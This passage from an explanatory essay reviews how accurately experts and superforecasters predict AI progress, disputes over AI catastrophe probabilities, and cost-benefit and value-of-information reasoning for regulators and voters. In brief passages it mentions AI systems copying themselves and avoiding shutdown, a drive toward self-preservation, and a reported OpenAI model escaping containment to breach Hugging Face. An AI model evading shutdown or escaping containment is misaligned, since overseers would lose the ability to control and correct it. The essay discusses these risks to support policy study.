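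average of the individual scores = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Averaging therefore improves accuracy most when people disagree. The median works in a similar way, though it has no such exact formula. But averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares. If both advisers say 2 percent, their average is also 2 percent. Even the tournament's combined forecasts did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat the one that predicted no change.

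### A panel that answers every month

The tournament was a single event, so it couldn't track how opinions changed. In June 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to survey every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The panel's 339 experts are leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, the sort of people a government would consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

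Each question comes with background data and a rule for deciding the answer, and participants earn more if they are accurate. For many questions, they also give a range around their best guess, which will eventually let the institute test whether they are overconfident. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster 90 minutes.

Few of the invited specialists take part. The institute recruited its four groups from lists of about 4,000 people, of whom 280, or 7 percent, had completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the people on their original lists, which left the main conclusions unchanged. Weighting can correct for known characteristics of the people who didn't answer, such as their field, but not for differences in opinion that don't show up in such data.

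Inaccurate background data can also skew forecasts. The panel saw an estimate that 2 percent of Americans' working time involved help from generative AI, and its median forecast for 2030 was 18 percent. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. Some panellists might well have made higher forecasts if they had seen the revised figure.

About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's stated uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the experts expect drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect less than 10 percent. A minister who consults only one expert may get either answer, which is a practical reason to ask many.

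Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later, but a few forecasts can already be checked. In late 2025, panellists predicted the best score that any AI system would get on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

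The experts' forecast for 2030 was clearly too low, since AI reached it within weeks, but a single test of 15 problems can't show how much they misjudged AI. As a reader pointed out under the institute's post, the four leading models had each solved one problem when the survey took place, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems, so they were off by three. The older models had solved three different problems between them, so the best single score understated what AI systems could do collectively.

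In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on such tasks, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. Some participants may have answered after seeing the result, which would make the forecasts look better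 than they were.

A third question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test in which AI systems and people predict real events. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel's median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that maintains a pool of superforecasters, has an interest in their staying useful. By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters, the institute wrote in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

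The forecasts could still turn out right, because the best AI systems have drawn level with the superforecasters but not clearly beaten them. The differences between the two were within the margin of error. A separate competition on the forecasting site Metaculus also ended in a near tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the site's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, compared with about 20 points in spring 2025. The latest gap was far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

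Linear extrapolation also did fairly well here. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the institute extended the recent improvement on ForecastBench and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The panel's dates are for AI outperforming superforecasters, so comparing them with this estimate is slightly unfair to the panel.

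Superforecasters seem to be changing their minds faster than the experts. In the tournament they expected less AI progress than the experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In summer 2025 the panel also rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among those who answered again nine months later, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. It is a good sign that the superforecasters revised their views after being wrong, but nobody yet knows whether the new forecasts are better.

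### The disputed 23 percent

The panel's first results presented 23 percent as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the panellists' estimate of what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" fitted the previous years better than "moderate" or "slow". Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why the difference matters.

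To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be rapid. The expert expects 90 percent of panellists to say "rapid" if it is, and 20 percent to say so if it isn't. The best answer to the survey's question is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent. An expert who thinks the panel will vote at random could give the same answer with completely different beliefs about AI. Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation and instead stated how likely they thought rapid progress was. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

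The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so it can't score a direct forecast of that but can count votes. It added that each of its main findings rests on several questions. titotal accepted both points and suggested also asking for the direct probability, since an answer can be informative even if nobody can score it. That seems right, and it would take the panellists perhaps another minute.

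Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario isn't slow enough, a problem better wording wouldn't fix. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, but forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, put the arrival of a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Panellists who expect slower progress than the scenario describes have no option to choose, and the range on offer may push everyone's answers towards faster progress, so the 23 percent is a poor guide to what experts believe.

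### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The clearest evidence that forecasters expected too much from AI comes from Metaculus, where the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, with prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), who worked for the funder, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. When Prieto pooled all 69 questions, the errors cancelled out, leaving no sign of bias in either direction.

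Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, so Prieto doubts the conclusion that AI does better on tests than people expect but matters less in the world. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on when conferences take place. Most of the answers also came in before or shortly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

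The Metaculus forecasters weren't very accurate overall. On a scale where treating every possible answer as equally likely scores 0, their combined forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, which is probably more than enough to get most of the benefit of averaging.

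Famous people have made bolder predictions. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an unsigned website that tracks them, had judged five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had expected AI to replace radiologists, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected it to write 90 percent of code by 2025, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth miss, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, is vague enough that another judge might have counted it as correct. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal. The site picks the most attention-getting claims it can find, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about experts in general. But the misses show why an official who hears only from company leaders could get the opposite impression from one who reads the tournament results.

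### Too slow or too sure

Most of these forecasts missed in a consistent direction within each subject, but the direction differed between subjects. For instance, expecting faster progress would have improved the Metaculus forecasters' predictions about benchmarks but worsened their predictions about computing power. It is harder to tell whether forecasters were also overconfident.

We can't tell from the tournament's four AI results whether forecasters' ranges were too low or too narrow, because all four results came in on the high side of the forecasts, and either fault could cause that. The tournament's other questions don't help much, because many were about dramatic events that didn't happen, and people who gave those events very low probabilities did well.

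When AI progress fell short of Metaculus forecasts, it landed in the lowest tenth of the predicted range more often than in the rest of the lower half. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have landed in the rest of the lower half four times as often as in the lowest tenth. So when these forecasters expected too much progress, they were also too sure of themselves. But Prieto tested all 69 questions together and found no significant sign of poor calibration, and on an earlier set of AI questions on the same site, forecasters were, if anything, slightly underconfident. The evidence of overconfidence is much weaker for AI forecasters than for the security officials in Friedman's surveys.

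Forecasters' revisions provide some indirect evidence that their errors lean in one direction. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Forecasts from markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier over about five years. People who are well calibrated shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise a forecast, because if they could, they would revise it now. One big jump could be a reasonable response to ChatGPT, but repeated moves in the same direction would suggest that forecasters keep reacting too little. Rewording the question can also move such dates by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the survey median moved, which weakens this evidence.

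The evidence that experts underestimate AI comes from few independent observations. The tournament provides four closely related outcomes, and the contests that began in 2021 used two of the same benchmarks. The panel adds one programming test with 15 problems and two forecasts that aren't final. The benchmark questions on Metaculus are more independent, since most of them closed before the tournament's surprises, but they are only one of four categories in a set of 69 questions.

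All of these observations also come from tests that researchers chose because AI still did badly on them. Developers then try to improve their models' scores, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release, because models get nearly everything right. Forecasters can therefore underestimate test scores without being equally wrong about what AI can do in an office or laboratory.

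Given this record, a government whose advisers say that AI is unlikely to pass some test of dangerous abilities within two years would be sensible to plan for it to happen sooner than they expect. The record doesn't justify the same correction to predictions of how many firms will adopt AI, and still less to estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

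The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1 percent and domain experts 9 percent. If he has, both groups will have given a low probability to something that happened, as they did on the Olympiad question. If he hasn't, both will score almost perfectly, and the result will reveal little about which group forecasts better.

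## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can guide policy

Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such estimates. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) lists the chances each group gave of AI causing human extinction by 2100.

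| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

A minister who asks a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster can get answers at least a hundredfold apart.

Four months of debate did little to narrow the gap, and few participants changed their minds despite the rewards for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which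 fits that explanation. Some participants blamed the format, which consisted largely of slow written exchanges between strangers.

The official can't use track records to pick a side either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. The experts also weren't a neutral sample. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and worry about AI extinction is common in that movement.

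The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. Members of the public gave probabilities of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in X") than when it asked for a percentage. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who think about probabilities more often. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could change their estimates by a factor of ten.

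### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and a single subject. Eleven were experts who were very concerned about AI, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

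Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

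The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement didn't come only from misunderstanding. Both also expected powerful AI, giving a median probability of around 90 percent that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

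Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Someone who expects trouble in the 2040s can't wait for evidence the way a sceptic who expects it centuries from now can.

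The two groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics and a no would reassure the others, but on average the answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the institute's example of a fairly informative question, a sceptic would move from 1 percent to 3.4 percent after a worrying answer and to 0.4 percent after a reassuring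 one. The worrying answer would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below 20 percent. Officials should therefore expect most of the disagreement to remain after a few more years of testing.

Another possible explanation is that many AI experts don't know the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Their answers formed two clusters: some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves, and others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

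Field found that 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract misstates this as the share who had heard of it.) Fifty-eight percent had little or no familiarity with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be more worried.

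Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. When Field gave participants one of four short passages, chosen at random, their views barely changed. The 22 people in the earlier project knew each other's arguments well and still disagreed. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, so the percentages may not describe AI researchers in general.

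In the survey, 43 percent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth therefore held both views.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Much higher figures reached the press in July 2026, when Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions within five years. The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own.

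Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds of the study, which covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

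Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy, so it didn't have to kill anyone. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after noticing that some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues put the estimates for 2030 from earlier forecasting projects at 0.01 to 0.35 percent and attribute their own higher figures to their more lenient definition. The definition probably explains much of the difference, but nobody asked the same people for estimates under both definitions.

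The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can pull much higher. If nine experts say 2 percent and one says 90, the average is about 11 percent. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Many had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues concede that volunteers may be unusually worried. They also concede that their panel was chosen for knowledge of AI risk, not forecasting accuracy. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

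Combining the 18 risks into a single probability would also be a mistake, because the study didn't collect estimates of how they were related. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 percent.

Despite these caveats, Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that this would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of step from an expert panel's estimate to a legal duty.

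### The case against using the numbers

In a new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor say they reissued their essay after more than two years because policymakers are paying unprecedented attention to P(doom), while the estimates are no more rigorous than in 2024. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel. They address the policymakers who receive these probabilities, and start from the premise that a government must be able to explain to people why it is restricting them. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none works for AI extinction.

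Forecasters can estimate a probability from similar past cases, as car insurers do with earlier accidents, but nothing like human extinction caused by AI has happened before. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

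A good theory can help people estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls with size. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to destroy agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory exists for these.

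That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody should believe an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens are about to land. They add that scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. If they answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and on those questions exaggerating adds less than 0.0001 to the average penalty.

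The trillion figure depends heavily on that set-up. Suppose researchers asked only about unrelated events with a true probability of one in a million. A forecaster who gave each of 1,000 such events a 1 percent chance would expect about ten to happen, and when none did, the exaggeration would be obvious. So researchers could identify people who overestimate rare risks in general, but this wouldn't show who is right about AI.

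Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high P(doom) signals commitment to the cause. They acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but leave them aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

This last step rests on the political principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It therefore applies to governments and not to companies. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may be useful to private decision-makers, so a frontier developer can't cite their argument as a reason to ignore its own staff's estimates.

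### Deciding without a precise figure

A government that does nothing is also acting on a belief about the risk. Suppose a policy costs *C*, a disaster would cost *L*, and the policy would remove a fraction *r* of the chance of disaster. On a simple cost-benefit test, the policy is worth adopting if the probability *p* is high enough:

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. A testing rule that costs $1 billion and prevents one in ten such disasters is worth it if the probability of disaster exceeds 1 percent. A pause in development that costs $100 billion and prevents half of them is worth it only if the probability exceeds 20 percent. A legislator who accepts these costs and effects but votes against the testing rule is acting as if the probability were below 1 percent, even if she says that nobody can know it.

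Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government doesn't owe anyone the same justification for leaving them alone. This is reasonable when people risk only their own lives or money. It is much less convincing when a company's product endangers other people, because they too can ask why the government allowed it.

The legislator may not need a precise probability. If the plausible estimates run from 2 to 15 percent, she can support the testing rule and oppose the pause without deciding which estimate is right. One sceptic in the 2023 project went further and said that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance. But if the plausible estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, the testing rule is justified only toward the high end, so the range doesn't settle whether she should support it.

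An official who wants a single number should use the average over the possibilities. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 2 percent, for example, should report about 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates may be inflated partly because scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting this average, even when it is well above what they would intuitively call their belief. But the average is the right figure for a cost-benefit calculation.

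Thresholds become less helpful when the disaster is extinction. A 0.12 percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of almost ten million lives, so even the sceptics' estimate seems to justify nearly any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. When *L* is enormous, the formula's result depends almost entirely on whether *r* is positive. The real disagreement is therefore about whether a measure would reduce the risk at all, which officials cannot learn from any estimate of P(doom). A national pause might reduce the risk, or it might increase it by letting less careful developers abroad take the lead.

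Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader commented under their essay, someone who considers the risk impossible to estimate should be wary of claiming to know what increases it.

Another reader pointed out that estimates of AI risk have no clear baseline. An astronomer can calculate how often asteroids would hit Earth if nobody tried to deflect them, but nobody can make the equivalent calculation for AI because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. For example, the three participants who lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention had included the expected response in their forecasts. If officials did less because the estimates were lower, the lower estimates would no longer be justified.

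The Delphi study comes closest to estimating what policy could achieve. When its experts assumed "pragmatic" safeguards, their estimates fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and from about 17 to 7 percent for reckless competition between developers or states. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, so each expert could imagine a different set. They also didn't ask which measures would work, so a legislator can't use these differences to judge any particular bill.

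### Which policies each argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against burdensome restrictions supported mainly by a survey's probability estimate. Their example is a ban on releasing models openly, which would deprive identifiable companies and users of something valuable because of a speculative danger. Supporters of such a ban need to explain how the harm would come about and why the ban would prevent it. A test showing that a particular model helps novices make a pathogen would be a much better reason than a panel's median estimate. It would also be closer to the evidence that the sceptics in the 2023 project said would change their minds.

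The argument has much less force against rules on testing, security and incident reporting. These rules cost less and also help against fraud and cyberattacks, which are already happening. Axios reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A legislature can require companies to report such incidents without taking a view on the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

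Taken strictly, that last condition is too demanding. It would rule out a cheap precaution whose only benefit is to reduce the chance of extinction, no matter how many experts put that chance at 3 percent. Governments routinely pay for precautions against disasters that may never happen. The objection to coercion is also weaker when the government spends public money on safety research than when it forbids a company from releasing a product.

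But the exact probability matters most for setting budgets. A vote on a testing rule may come out the same whether the probability is 1 percent or 10 percent, whereas a budget can be adjusted to match the probability. Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk management standard that advises organisations to spend in proportion to expected harm. A government that applied this advice to AI extinction would spend about eight times as much if it used the estimate of the tournament's median AI expert rather than that of the median superforecaster.

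## Why voters and officials may stay uninformed

Officials who are unsure how dangerous an AI model is can often pay for more evidence before they decide. To judge whether the evidence is worth the money, they have to estimate what they would gain from it, using the same beliefs that it might correct. Someone who is confident but wrong will therefore tend to see little point in checking.

### A regulator who can test first

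Suppose a regulator must either restrict a new AI model or allow it. Restricting it costs society 10, whether or not the model is dangerous. Allowing it costs 100 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. A regulator who puts the probability of danger at *p* expects allowing the model to cost 100*p*, so the threshold for restricting it is 10 percent. (This is the cost-benefit test used earlier for AI disasters, with a restriction that removes the danger completely.)

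Now add a test that always gives the right answer. The regulator would restrict the model only if the test found it dangerous, at an expected cost of 10*p*. The value of information is what the regulator expects to save by testing first:

Below 10 percent: 100*p* − 10*p* = 90*p*

Above 10 percent: 10 − 10*p* = 10(1 − *p*)

If the test costs 2, only regulators with a credence between about 2.2 and 80 percent will buy it.

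| Credence that the model is dangerous | Choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Buys the test for 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Allow | 0.9 | No |
| 8 percent | Allow | 7.2 | Yes |
| 10 percent | Either | 9.0 | Yes |
| 50 percent | Restrict | 5.0 | Yes |
| 95 percent | Restrict | 0.5 | No |

The value peaks at 10 percent rather than 50 because information is worth most to people who can't decide what to do. A regulator at 50 percent is most uncertain about the model but has a fairly clear idea of what to do about it.

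The sceptic, who puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 1 percent, and the alarmed official, who puts it at 95 percent, both think the test is a waste of money. Both calculate correctly from what they believe. But suppose a well-informed person would put the chance at 8 percent. The sceptic will allow the model, and testing first would save 7.2 on average, eight times what the sceptic thinks. The alarmed official will restrict it at a cost of 10. Testing first would reduce the average cost to 0.8, saving 9.2, about eighteen times what the official thinks.

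Confident officials are sometimes right not to test. If the sceptic's 1 percent estimate rests on good evidence, the test is worth only 0.9. But an official who reached the same estimate carelessly would make the same choice, and Friedman's surveys of security officials showed that feeling certain is a poor guide to whether an estimate is well founded.

A little self-doubt is enough to make the test worth buying for the sceptic. If the sceptic admits a one in ten chance of having badly misjudged the model, in which case the right figure would be 40 percent, the sceptic's credence should be 4.9 percent, and the test is worth 4.4. The alarmed official needs more doubt, because a needless restriction costs only 10. A one in ten chance that the right figure is 8 percent lowers the official's credence only to about 86 percent, where the test is worth 1.4. That chance has to be one in five before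 the test is worth buying.

### Bad tests, slow tests and who pays

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test misses one in five dangerous models and wrongly flags one in five safe ones. If it flags the model, the sceptic's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 1 percent to just under 4 percent, and the sceptic still allows it. A regulator who started at 50 percent and sees a clean result moves to 20 percent and still restricts the model. The test is worth nothing to either of them because neither result would change their decision. At a price of 2, this test is worth buying only for regulators who start between about 5 and 23 percent, a much narrower range than for the perfect test. More accurate tests would therefore persuade more officials to use them, and would give better answers to officials who already test.

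Officials who want evidence may still disagree about which test to buy. For example, a strict test might catch every dangerous model but also flag 30 percent of safe ones, while a lenient test might never flag a safe model but miss 30 percent of dangerous ones. A regulator who thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous values the lenient test at 3.15 and the strict one at 1.65. A regulator who puts the chance at 50 percent values the strict test at 3.5 and the lenient one at nothing, because a clean result from the lenient test would still leave a 23 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If each test costs 2, the regulators will buy different tests, and each will think the other wasted the money.

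Delay also reduces the value of testing. If the test takes up a tenth of the period the decision covers, and any harm would be spread evenly over that period, the test loses a tenth of its value. If the harm would come early, the test loses most of its value to an official who leaves the model on sale while waiting for the result.

The example also treats society's gains and losses as the regulator's own, which is probably its least realistic assumption. The law professor Matthew Stephenson explains in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011) that most discussions of who should make a government decision take the expertise of the possible decision-makers as given. But officials have to work to become experts, and how much they work depends on what they get out of it, which may be much less than what society gets. Stephenson calls the result "public underinvestment in information".

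Suppose an official feels 1 percent of society's gains and losses. At a credence of 8 percent, the perfect test is worth 7.2 to society and 0.072 to the official. If the official counts the effort of arranging the test as a loss of 0.1, the official won't arrange it. The same problem arises between governments. If ten countries would each gain 1.5 from a test that costs 2, each has a reason to wait for another country to pay for it, although together they would gain 15. Stephenson credits the economist Gordon Tullock with an early account of the general problem in 1971, and adds that Tullock despaired of finding any real solution.

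### Voters

Voters have the least to gain from getting their own decisions right. Suppose good AI policy is worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Knowing which candidate has the better policy is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her. The economist Anthony Downs made this kind of argument famous in the 1950s. Economists use the term rational ignorance for staying uninformed because the benefit you expect from learning doesn't justify the time and effort.

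The argument for staying uninformed is weaker for voters who care about other people. If good policy is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million citizens, an altruistic voter's one in ten million chance of deciding the election is worth $30,000, which would justify a lot of reading. But the reading only helps if it shows her which candidate is right, changes her vote, and concerns a promise that the winner will keep. If the chance of all that is one in a thousand, the reading is worth $30, and most people value a weekend more than that. So an altruist can also reasonably stay ignorant about AI, though it is a closer call.

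Rational ignorance doesn't explain confident beliefs, since a voter who knows that she has read nothing about AI ought to be unsure about it. The economist Bryan Caplan tries to explain the confidence in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. According to Pomona College's *Rational Irrationality* (2024), a set of course notes on the book, Caplan argues that voters lose nothing by being wrong and can often benefit from it. The incentives are reversed when people decide what to buy or where to work, because they suffer the consequences of those mistakes themselves. So an intelligent person can be sensible about mortgages but careless about trade policy.

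Beliefs about AI fit Caplan's description fairly well. For most people, an opinion on whether AI could kill everyone doesn't affect the risk, but it can make them look serious or ridiculous to their friends. People whose pensions are invested in technology companies have a small reason to dismiss the danger, and people who already dislike those companies have a small reason to believe in it. When people gain nothing from being accurate, they may believe what small reasons like these favor.

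We can't use the theory to tell which side is wrong about AI risk. Caplan himself doubts there is a meaningful chance of AI going terribly, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him and is much more worried. Either side can say that its opponents hold their view because they would suffer little from being wrong, and both may be right about some of them.

Polls are consistent with the idea that most people have opinions on AI but don't do much with them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People can say this without spending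 the time needed to find out whether they should be concerned. The five-country survey came a year before an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, so AI may rank higher now.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue instead that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. On this account, the regulator in the example would find learning about AI risk unpleasant as well as time-consuming, and so have more reason to avoid it. But much of the psychological evidence comes from other subjects, such as cancer care. The researchers also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that motivate people rather than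 inform them. A parent who becomes worried about chatbots and children, for example, may demand regulation without learning anything about biological weapons.

### Legislators

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions shape policy more than voters do when the public pays little attention to an issue. Low public attention leaves legislators free to follow their own judgement on AI, but few voters will reward them for improving that judgement.

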